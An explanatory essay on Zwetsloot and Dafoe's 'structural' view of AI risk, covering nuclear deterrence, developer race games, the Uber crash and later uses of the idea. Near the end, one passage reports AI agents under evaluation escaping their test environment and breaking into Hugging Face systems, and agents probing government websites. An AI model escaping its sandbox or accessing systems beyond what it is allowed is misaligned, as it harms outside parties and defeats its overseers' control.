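# Accidents, Misuse and Structure: Zwetsloot and Dafoe's Framing of AI Risk

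## What did Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue in 2019?

Discussions of AI risk often sort it by immediate cause into misuse, where somebody uses an AI system to do harm, and accidents, where the system does something nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that these two categories miss a great deal, because a technology can also do harm by changing the circumstances in which people make decisions. They proposed adding what they called the structural perspective. The phrase "structural risk" is now used in AI governance, the field that studies how states, firms and international bodies should manage AI.

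The essay appeared on 11 February 2019 in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, with research posts at Georgetown and Oxford. Allan Dafoe was an associate professor at Oxford, where he directed the Center for the Governance of AI. The centre, now called GovAI, lists his current post as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind. Zwetsloot founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service with Joan Gass in 2022. It places people with technical expertise in the US government, and the two lead it together, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026).

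Governments had only recently taken up AI when the essay came out. Nearly 20 countries had adopted national AI plans, Canada and France had launched an international panel modelled on the one for climate change, and the US Congress had set up a commission on AI and national security. Many of these initiatives had a mandate to reduce risk, and the prevailing approach divided risk into accidents and misuse.

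### The last step in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act out of malice. The main example is the deepfake, a realistic but synthetic photo, video or recording that someone might use to disrupt an election or commit fraud. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways nobody intended. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits something.

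Each category has its own remedies. People worried about misuse, such as deepfakes, discuss whether to review AI research before publication and how to keep powerful tools away from those who would abuse them. People worried about accidents, such as collisions, try to make systems interpretable, so that humans have some insight into what the algorithm is doing, and robust, so that an error or an unfamiliar situation does not cause a catastrophe.

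Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not object to any of this work, but they argued that all of it focuses on the last step in a causal chain. The misuse and accident categories direct attention to the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then targets that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on plainly dangerous products, and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, and a government might have intervened at any earlier step.

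In some cases, nobody misuses the technology in the last step and nothing malfunctions. The essay's example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent reading, the European railways helped to cause the war, even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them. Armies mobilised by train on interlocking timetables, so a general staff could not easily call up only part of its forces, or stop halfway, without disrupting the rest. A government that hesitated while its neighbour mobilised would fall behind, so each had a reason to order full mobilisation early, even if it only wanted to defend itself.

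Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered. The example is therefore weak evidence about what happened in 1914, but a plausible mechanism is enough to show that a technology could work perfectly, in the hands of people with defensible motives, and still make a disaster more likely. The example does not establish whether AI works this way.

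### Structure, agency and the counterfactual test

The word "structural" comes from social science, where structure means the environment and incentives that shape what people, firms and states choose to do, and agency means what a particular person or organisation does within them. The essay lists questions for applying this idea to any new technology. Does it blur the line between defensive and offensive actions, so that a cautious state looks aggressive? Does it create capabilities that spread easily and can be used for both good and harm? Does it make people less certain of the facts, or more likely to misread each other? Does it give someone a new way to profit in ways that harm the public, or to improve performance by reducing safety? Does it make a competition look winner-take-all?

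None of these questions is about a malicious user or a bug, so an analyst could answer yes to all of them for a product that had passed all its safety tests.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structure from agency most clearly by asking whether the risk would have been much lower if one agent alone had behaved differently. With misuse, that agent is the malicious individual, whose motives, incentives or access one might hope to change. With accidents, it is an engineer, who might have been more patient, competent or careful. In both cases, a change in one agent's behaviour could significantly reduce the chance of harm. The structural perspective starts from the assumption that in many situations it would not. For example, if the railway reading of July 1914 is right, an anxious minister's replacement would have faced the same timetables.

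Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare AI risk to an avalanche. It may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than which skier or falling branch set off the avalanche, since something will eventually set one off on a steep enough slope.

The test is a matter of degree, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe refer to risk that is "basically" unchanged and give no threshold at which a case becomes structural. They present the test as an aid to seeing where policy might act. Later writers have argued about whether it can also define a separate class of risks.

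### How AI could change the structure: nuclear deterrence

The structural perspective covers how AI affects environments and incentives, and how existing environments and incentives affect decisions about AI. The essay's fullest example of AI's effect on structure is nuclear deterrence.

Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy strikes first. While both sides have this ability, starting a nuclear war is suicidal. States protect it by putting missiles in hardened silos, on trucks that keep moving, and in submarines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that AI, together with other new technologies, might collect and process data well enough to let some states find and destroy weapons that had been safe in hiding. Fear of losing its ability to retaliate could then push even a defensively minded state to escalate first in a crisis,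 whether or not the fighting involved AI.

An illustrative calculation shows where the pressure to strike first comes from. Suppose two states are in a crisis, neither wants war, and peace involves no loss. Let *S* be the loss a state expects if it strikes first, mainly from retaliation. Let *D* be its loss if it is struck first, and *q* its own estimate of the chance that its rival is about to attack. The expected loss from waiting is then *D* × *q*. Striking looks better once *D* × *q* is greater than *S*, which happens when *q* exceeds *S*/*D*.

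With secure arsenals on both sides, *S* and *D* are both 100. The ratio is 1, and since no probability can exceed 1, the state never gains by striking first, however much it fears an attack. Now suppose AI tracking exposes most of the rival's missiles. A first strike would destroy many of them, so retaliation would be weaker and *S* would fall to 40. The state would then gain by striking first if it thought the probability of being attacked was above 40%.

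The change also affects the state whose missiles are exposed. It may think that an enemy first strike would now destroy its arsenal and leave it with no influence over how the war ends. If that raises *D* to 150 while *S* stays at 100, its threshold drops too.

| Situation of the state | *S* | *D* | Striking looks cheaper once *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arsenals are secure | 100 | 100 | 100%, so never |
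| It can track its rival's missiles | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Its rival can track its missiles | 100 | 150 | about 67% |

Each government's fear can increase the other's. Each knows that the other's threshold has fallen, which is a reason to raise its own estimate of *q*, and the other can follow that reasoning and raise its estimate in turn. Peace is still the best outcome for both, and they may still reach it, but they now have to trust each other to keep it.

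The counterfactual test does not give an entirely clear answer here, because a calmer president in one country would make that country less likely to strike and so reduce the overall risk somewhat. But the rival could not be sure of her intentions, and the thresholds set by the technology would remain the same. Changing them would require hiding the missiles better or limiting the means of finding them.

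### Is the nuclear danger real?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that it "remains to be seen" how plausible the scenario is. Seven years later, the most careful answer is much the same. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) says it is unclear whether AI-driven surveillance will undermine second-strike forces, because militaries have barely begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems and nobody has the evidence to settle the matter.

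He does give reasons to doubt the strong version. Knowing where a missile truck is at one moment is not enough to destroy it. An attacker would have to follow all the trucks at once across a large country, pass their positions to its forces and launch, and the trucks would have moved by the time its weapons arrived. At sea, underwater drones have limited size, weight and power, and communication through water is poor. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take a vast number of sensors. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) similarly concludes that the laws of physics keep the oceans "far from transparent" for now.

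The attacker also needs near-perfect success. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out on the podcast 80,000 Hours that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor could deny the attacker any meaningful victory. Suppose the rival has ten hidden launchers, any one of which could inflict the full cost of 100, and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all ten is about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of retaliation and an *S* of 40. With fifty launchers, the chance of destroying them all falls below 8%, and *S* rises to about 92. The attacker would need a roughly 99% chance against each launcher to bring *S* back down to 40. Large improvements in tracking can therefore leave deterrence almost intact if they still fall a few percentage points short of certainty.

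The defender would also take countermeasures. Winter-Levy mentions jamming, and decoys that play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. He grants that submarines could be vulnerable temporarily. From the 1960s to the 1980s, for example, the US Navy was at times quite good at following Soviet submarines.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, disagrees, mainly on grounds of cost. He thinks the equipment for a disarming strike has been unaffordable, but that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of designing and building military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford dense constellations of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived. Its rivals could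 not build countermeasures fast enough.

The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Horowitz considers only AI that performs specific tasks, such as recognising a launcher in an image, and sets aside systems general enough to speed up research across the board. Pimpale's forecast depends on that speed-up, and on one country having it well before its rivals. Winter-Levy's countermeasures need time, which the defender may not have if AI progress is quick and lopsided. But seawater limits detection even with cheap satellites, and Pimpale himself says that laser detection needs clear weather and reaches only about 200 metres down. His scenario also needs several very large projects to succeed together. It deserves to be taken seriously as a possibility for the next decade, but it is some way from being the most likely outcome.

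Much of the structural argument holds even if the sceptics are right about the engineering, because *q* is a belief. Horowitz writes that if a country lost confidence in these forces, that alone could increase the pressure to strike first. Pimpale similarly expects powers that merely believe their deterrent is weakening to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time they allow for decisions, and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack.

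There are already signs of such a belief. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports on a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers worry that American AI could help locate and strike China's nuclear missiles. Military researchers do not set nuclear policy, and writing about threats is part of their job. Still, they express the fear that the 2019 essay described, in one of the countries where it would matter most.

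The essay mentions other possible effects and points to research on them by others, but does not work any of them out. AI might help attackers in cyberspace more than defenders, which would give states a reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis rather than during one. Outside security, AI might favour big companies through increasing returns to scale, make replacing workers with machines more attractive, or make personal data easier to collect and sell.

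### How structure shapes decisions about AI

Existing pressures also affect how people build and use AI, and can contribute to events that at first look like plain accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which they attribute in part to career and market pressures on the engineers.

The paper's military example is weapons that act without human control. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, knew that such weapons carried a serious risk of accidents. He still thought the United States might adopt them if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". A better briefing on the technical risks would not change his reasoning, because he had already taken them into account.

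Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to put AI to dangerous uses in its nuclear systems. A state that feels exposed has more reason to automate its warning systems or speed up its response. So if AI surveillance weakened a state's confidence in those forces, it could lead that state to use AI in riskier ways.

Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the pressures by regulating and assigning liability, and everyone has to comply, even if reluctantly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say the usual obstacle is that regulators lack money and expertise. Between countries, the same shortage exists, and no higher authority can impose a solution.

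### The recommendations

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered the structural perspective as a "complement" to the misuse and accident perspectives. They called the existing work on misuse and accidents useful, and they acknowledged that more and better engineers at Uber might have helped. But they argued that a government that addresses only misuse and accidents, for example by prosecuting fraud and testing cars, will work on too narrow a range of problems with too limited a set of tools.

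Zwetsloot and Dafoe first recommended bringing a wider range of experts into AI policy. People concerned with misuse were turning to experts in fields such as biotechnology, and those concerned with accidents were turning to machine learning engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add social scientists and historians, many of whom spend their careers studying how wars, segregation or climate change come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. They partly blamed social scientists for their own absence, because those outside economics had been slow to take an interest in AI. The social scientists and historians would also need to work with technical experts, since nobody can work out the strategic consequences of a system without knowing what it does.

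The second was to spend more time on collective norms and institutions. If the situation pushes everyone towards risky behaviour, a company or country that holds back alone may achieve little. A coordinated change is often the most effective policy, and sometimes the only effective one.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that cooperation between states is difficult. The parties need a common definition of the problem and agreement on where to draw the lines. They also need the technical means to check compliance and the political means to punish violations. Even then, success is not guaranteed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw these difficulties as a reason to begin early, while things were relatively calm, so that states would not have to argue about how to deliberate during an emergency.

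As encouraging examples, Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. The treaty fits the arithmetic well, because missile defences lower *S* by stopping some of the retaliation. Limiting them kept a first strike damaging to whichever side launched it. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, which supports the essay's caution that such arrangements may hold only "for a while".

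Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that agreements like these are possible because structural risks are collective, so even rivals stand to gain from reducing them. Pimpale is doubtful where one country is far ahead. He writes that arms control has worked only when it burdened both sides equally, and that a leader has no incentive to sign a treaty that benefits only the laggard. If both states can track each other's missiles, *S* is 40 and *D* is 150 for each, which puts both thresholds at about 27%, and both would be safer with thresholds of 100%. If only one can, a treaty would require it to give up an advantage, and the shared danger of war may or may not be enough to persuade it.

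## Does competition make AI developers take more risk?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim that outside pressures can lead people to take risks with AI depends mostly on competition. In a race, developers or states gain by moving faster and may give up safety to do so. A small game shows how this could happen even if all of them would prefer a safer result.

### A race between two developers

Two developers compete to build a system worth 100 to whoever finishes first. The loser gets nothing. Each chooses to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a fast developer beats a careful one 80% of the time. The winner has an accident 20% of the time if it was fast and 5% of the time if it was careful, and an accident reduces its payoff by 50.

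A careful winner can therefore expect to keep 100 − (5% × 50) = 97.5, and a fast winner 100 − (20% × 50) = 90. Multiplying each figure by the developer's chance of winning gives its expected payoff.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 48.75 | 19.5 |
| Developer is fast | 72 | 45 |

Going fast is better against a careful rival (72 rather than 48.75) and also against a fast one (45 rather than 19.5). So both developers go fast and get 45 each, when they could have had 48.75 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

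The chance of an accident is 20% when both developers are fast and 5% when both are careful. If only one is careful, it is 17%, because the fast developer usually wins. A developer that slowed down alone would lose more than half its expected payoff and make the world only slightly safer. The essay's counterfactual test identifies cases like this.

The result depends on the numbers, though. If speed raises the chance of winning only to 52%, going fast against a careful rival brings 46.8, less than the 48.75 from also being careful. Being careful against a fast rival also brings 46.8, more than the 45 from also going fast. Being careful is therefore better whatever the rival does. The same is true in the original game if the winner loses more than about 333 in an accident.

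When the loss from an accident is between about 222 and 333, a developer does best by copying its rival. If the loss is 300, for example, a developer facing a careful rival gets 42.5 by being careful and 32 by going fast. Facing a fast rival, it gets 17 by being careful and 20 by going fast. Two developers would therefore both be careful if they trusted each other, and would race otherwise. Reassurance might be enough to stop such a race. It would not be enough in the original game, where each developer would gain by breaking its promise, so somebody would have to enforce the agreement.

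### Who pays for the accident?

A commenter on Dafoe's 2020 post about AI governance objected that competition does not always push companies to cut corners on safety. Customers often pay extra for safety, as they do with cars and baby products, and companies advertise it. The commenter agreed that competition would probably make AI less safe, but thought the real cause was externalities, the costs a decision imposes on people other than the decision-maker. The commenter argued that the safety of advanced AI would not be a big problem if it endangered only its developers and their customers.

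Dafoe replied that he had meant safety for the developer, and perhaps for the world, rather than for customers. Competition rewards safety where it helps a company win. He was concerned with the part of safety that doesn't help a company win, which companies neglect. He defined competitive pressure as a slope, meaning how much a developer's chance of winning rises as it invests more in winning while its rival's investment stays the same. The slope is flat if the contest is close to a lottery, or if one side is so far ahead that effort makes no difference. It can be steep when the two are nearly even. In the game above, going fast against a careful rival adds 30 percentage points to the chance of winning in the original version and 2 points in the version where care wins.

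Dafoe accepted that externalities can make a race much worse, but he said a race can happen without them. A person may rationally accept more danger to himself to keep up in a tougher contest. The race also creates an externality between the competitors, because whatever raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's, so both invest too much in winning.

The game supports Dafoe on this point, because the developers end up worse off even though it has no outside victims. But their combined loss is only 7.5. If an accident also does 1,000 in harm to the public, the expected public harm rises from 50 to 200 when both developers go fast, an increase twenty times the developers' own loss. Competition alone can produce a race, but externalities probably account for most of the harm people fear from one.

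One remedy would be for a court to make the winner pay for the public's losses. An accident would then cost the winner 1,050, and both companies would do better by being careful. This works only if the company can pay. A company that would go bankrupt after losing 200 would still do better by going fast, so the government would need to check safety before an accident as well as award damages afterwards.

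### Can regulation end a race?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that races to the bottom on safety are an old and well-understood problem. American steamboat, mining, meatpacking and garment companies went through them because they could pass the cost of poor safety on to others, and neither customers nor workers could easily judge the danger. Once regulation makes companies bear the cost, they write, "the race goes away". Regulation can do this through inspections and standards, liability, or labels that show buyers what they are getting.

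Narayanan and Kapoor's main AI example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively, had the best safety results and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped to cause these differences in success. That is plausible, especially for Cruise, but a handful of companies is a small sample, and the careless ones suffered commercially only after their cars had hurt people.

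They also give a contrary case, in which social media companies copied TikTok's heavy use of recommendation algorithms and arguably paid too little attention to safety, while regulators were slow to respond. It is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm harmed a particular person, or society at large, than to show whose car hit someone, so the company is less likely to be held responsible.

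Zwetsloot and Dafoe also cite aviation as an industry that regulation made safe, but its recent history is less reassuring. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, describe how Boeing came to build the 737 MAX, which crashed twice in 2018 and 2019. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing chose to modify an old design because this was quicker and cheaper than creating a new one. The modified plane needed software to compensate for its larger engines, and in both crashes that software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. Boeing's own employees had done much of the regulator's certification work. Regulation can reduce the pressure to race without removing it, and may become less effective over time if the regulator comes to depend on the companies.

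Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect a race between countries, because if a government allows unsafe AI, the accidents will mostly happen at home. They compare AI with nuclear power, which produced a public backlash in many countries and no arms race. However, they leave out military AI, so their argument does not answer Robert Work's worry about autonomous weapons. They also focus more on how people deploy AI than on how companies develop it.

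Events in 2026 have made that second limit more important. Barkett and colleagues recount that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was still evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had deployed these agents, and an outside company bore some of the harm. Regulation may also have less time to work than it had with steamboats. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulators could act too late if adoption is very rapid, though they had seen no sign of such rapid adoption in consequential tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their expectation that advanced AI will spread slowly.

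### The Uber crash

The 2019 essay's main evidence that competition leads to accidents was a crash involving an Uber test car. On 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Citing press reports, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that engineers had disabled the car's emergency brakes under career and market pressure.

The essay came out nine months before the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report on the collision. That report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a more complicated account.

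The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched several times. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

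Uber's software then delayed any braking for one second. Uber had designed it to do this when avoiding a collision required very hard braking, while the system checked the hazard or the human operator took over. If braking within the system's limits could still prevent the crash after that second, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently.

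The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which turned off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them. In simulations by Volvo, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others.

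These are technical reasons, and the NTSB does not attribute either decision about the brakes to careers or competitors. That removes much of the support for the essay's version but does not disprove it, because the reasons came from the companies themselves, and a fear of false alarms could reflect both concern for safety and a wish for a smooth ride. Uber could also have fixed the conflict with Volvo's system before putting the cars on public roads. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority. The report does not establish why it had not done so earlier.

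The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

This seems to favour the accident perspective, since different behaviour by one person might have saved a life. But the investigators also noted that people are very bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom checked the footage. Even so, in the eleven months to February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Replacing this operator might have prevented this crash, but the risk of a similar crash would have remained.

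The clearest sign of a trade-off between safety and speed is a decision Uber made about five months earlier. Its test cars had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. In autumn 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It said that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that the decision gave the remaining operator more to do and left no second person to notice what the operator missed. This fits the structural reading well, though a company with no rivals might also want to test more cars with the same staff.

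The report lists Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. Arizona let companies test with a person in the car without applying for permission or submitting a safety plan. California required a permit, operator training and earlier tests in controlled conditions.

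The crash supports the broader claim that an organisation's priorities and a state's rules can make an accident more likely long before it happens. It only weakly supports the narrower claim that competition was responsible. After the crash, Uber also greatly reduced the risk without waiting for its rivals. It went back to two operators, monitored their attention in real time, and limited its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

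Barkett and colleagues explain how organisations can take more risk without anyone knowingly choosing danger. In the "normalization of deviance", an organisation breaks a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and the practice comes to seem normal. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly seen damage to the seals on its boosters, and each safe flight made the next one easier to approve. Pressure to keep to a schedule gradually shifted the burden of proof to those who wanted to delay, who had to show that a launch was unsafe. Similarly, Uber's operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode before the crash.

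They think AI companies are drifting in the same way, because competition makes safety tests look like obstacles to a release. They argue by analogy with three well-documented disasters they chose, which can show how such drift works but, as they acknowledge, not how often it ends badly.

### AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Some developers have planned for the possibility that a rival will be less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to relax those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

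One reasonable argument for this clause is that strict safeguards on one model protect fewer people if a similar model is available without them. But any developer can make the same argument, and the least careful one then sets the standard for the others. The clause resembles the middle version of the game, in which the best choice is to copy the rival. It shows that OpenAI expected competition to affect its safeguards, but not that OpenAI has lowered them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

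OpenAI's behaviour that summer suggests otherwise. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company announced that it had temporarily slowed its work, including a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capabilities. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety.

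OpenAI paused training again in September, after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and says it covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI has since run frontier training without live internet access.

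In the original race game, no developer would slow down alone, so these pauses are evidence against the bleakest view of competition. But they lasted less than four weeks in total and probably did little to weaken OpenAI's position. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Astra was already on sale by 11 September, and that demand was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI also had its own reasons to act, because its agents had caused the incidents and another incident could bring lawsuits or new restrictions. The pauses are therefore closer to the version of the game in which speed adds only two points to the chance of winning.

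Its main rival, Anthropic, did not follow. Axios reported in August that Anthropic considered such a pause unnecessary because its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. That may be true, but competition would give a company reason to believe it even if it were false.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause that rival developers would join, though Siddiqui noted that agreement might be difficult. The same week, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, "No company, industry, or government can meet this challenge alone." The structural perspective would predict these statements, but they are weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. A company might want its rivals to slow down because it cares about the total risk,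 because it fears losing its lead, or because it expects to meet the rules more easily than they would. A pause long enough for a competitor to overtake the company that paused would be a much stronger test, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has tried one.

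## How has the idea of structural risk been used since 2019?

The 2019 essay treated structure mainly as a perspective, a set of questions to ask about any danger from AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the phrase "structural risks" only in their closing paragraph. Later writers adopted it, and many listed structural risks as a third category alongside accidents and misuse. Using the term as a category requires deciding which risks belong in it, and writers have decided this in several different ways.

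### Dafoe's combustion engine

In a 2020 post about AI governance, Dafoe still wrote of three "lenses". His main example of structural risk was the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. He found it hard to blame any one person or group for these. If a carmaker had closed in 1910 to protect the climate, its customers would simply have bought from its competitors.

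The engine example extends the idea of structural risk further than the railway example does. In the railway account of July 1914, a few governments faced intense pressure for a few days, whereas climate change results from billions of ordinary decisions over more than a century. Dafoe noted that technology's effects can be diffuse, uncertain and delayed.

Dafoe connected structural risk to a view of what AI is. Much writing on AI risk focuses on superintelligence, a single system far more capable than any human. Dafoe added two other perspectives, an "ecology" of many interacting AI systems and AI as a general purpose technology like steam power or electricity. If superintelligence is coming soon, it makes sense to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. If AI is more like electricity, the danger is spread over many scenarios, and work on courts, markets and treaties becomes more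 valuable. Dafoe thought the uncertainty about which view is right justified supporting both kinds of work.

Dafoe also argued that structural changes could contribute to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He borrowed the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that raises this risk indirectly. Just as reducing smoking can do more against cancer than spending on chemotherapy, it might be worth acting on the factors that make a catastrophe more likely. His examples included better sensors that weaken nuclear deterrence, shifts in power that tempt states into war, and social media that leaves democracies less able to deliberate. He also described "value erosion", in which competitors sacrifice privacy, equality or anything else that slows them down, just as they might sacrifice safety.

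As a hypothetical example of an indirect effect, if AI raised the chance of a war between great powers from 10% to 12%, and such a war added five percentage points to the chance of an existential catastrophe, AI would have added 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand, to the chance of catastrophe. That is as large as Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century. But nobody can measure either input well, and a longer chain of causes multiplies the uncertainty.

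### The three terms become a list

By 2022, some authors were using the three terms without explaining them. Schuett's *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) analysed a provision in the EU's draft AI law that would require providers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce the systems' risks. It mentioned "accident, misuse, and structural risks" in passing, citing the 2019 essay in a footnote for the last. Schuett also worked at the centre that Dafoe had directed, so the influence is easy to trace.

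Schuett added that organisations developing and deploying AI need to manage these risks. That advice is straightforward for accidents and misuse, but on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account a single organisation can do little about a structural risk. Listing the three together makes it look as if one organisation could manage them all.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen credited Zwetsloot and Dafoe with the concept and took up the argument about indirect risk. They defined structural risks by how an AI system shapes its environment. This definition leaves out the other half of the 2019 perspective, how the environment shapes decisions about AI, although they discuss arms races elsewhere in the paper.

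Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed that AI already in use could raise existential risk even if nobody builds a system with human-level general intelligence. One way it could do so is by changing the balance of power between states and companies. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before the parties reached an agreement. A government that struggles to regulate such companies may also struggle to respond to larger dangers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present this as a hypothesis with plausible causal pathways, and do not estimate how much risk any pathway adds.

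### Kilian's causes and feedback loops

Kilian, a researcher at the Transformative Futures Institute, treated structural risk more systematically in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024, revised May 2025). He defines structural risks as "dynamics" that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider social and technical system. These dynamics include incentives, power imbalances and chains of events in which each side reacts to the other.

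Kilian cites both the 2019 essay and Dafoe's post, and builds on Sam Clarke's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which separated AI risks with structural causes from other risks that AI helps to cause. Kilian's framework has three parts.

An "antecedent structural cause" is a pre-existing feature of society that makes AI more dangerous. Kilian's example is the respected custom among programmers of publishing their work openly. This custom may lead a developer to release a powerful model in full. Others can then remove its safety guardrails with some further training, and the developer cannot recall or repair the copies.

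With an "antecedent AI system cause", the technology comes first and changes society. Kilian's example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. He argues that they gradually make users' preferences more predictable, often by steering users towards more extreme material, and that this increases polarisation. His evidence is weak in places. He writes that it is "widely believed" that social media contributed to the Brexit vote and the 2016 US election result, which does not establish how much the algorithms mattered.

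He calls the last part "deleterious feedback loops", in which an effect strengthens its own cause. For example, AI companies race each other, and governments that see AI as vital to national security invest more in it, which speeds up the companies. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China because it distrusts Chinese intentions. China responds by building up its own chip industry, and the distrust grows.

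The loops connect how AI affects structure with how structure affects AI, which the 2019 essay had asked about separately. They also show why the reaction to an event may matter more than the event itself. Suppose one developer cuts 10 days of safety testing, its rival responds with a cut half as large, and they keep responding to each other in this way. The cuts of 10, 5, 2.5 days and so on add up to 20 days. If each response is instead 90% as large as the cut before it, the total is 100 days. Halving the original cut would then save 50 days of testing, while weakening the responses from 90% to 50% would save 80.

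Kilian admits that sorting cases this way is a "chicken-and-egg problem" and says that all structural risks involve feedback. The boundary with misuse is also unclear. Under antecedent AI system causes, he includes a case in which people used a drug-discovery system to design chemical weapons, because AI had lowered the barrier to doing so. He thinks most AI risks have structural underpinnings, and at one point says that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective than as a class of risk.

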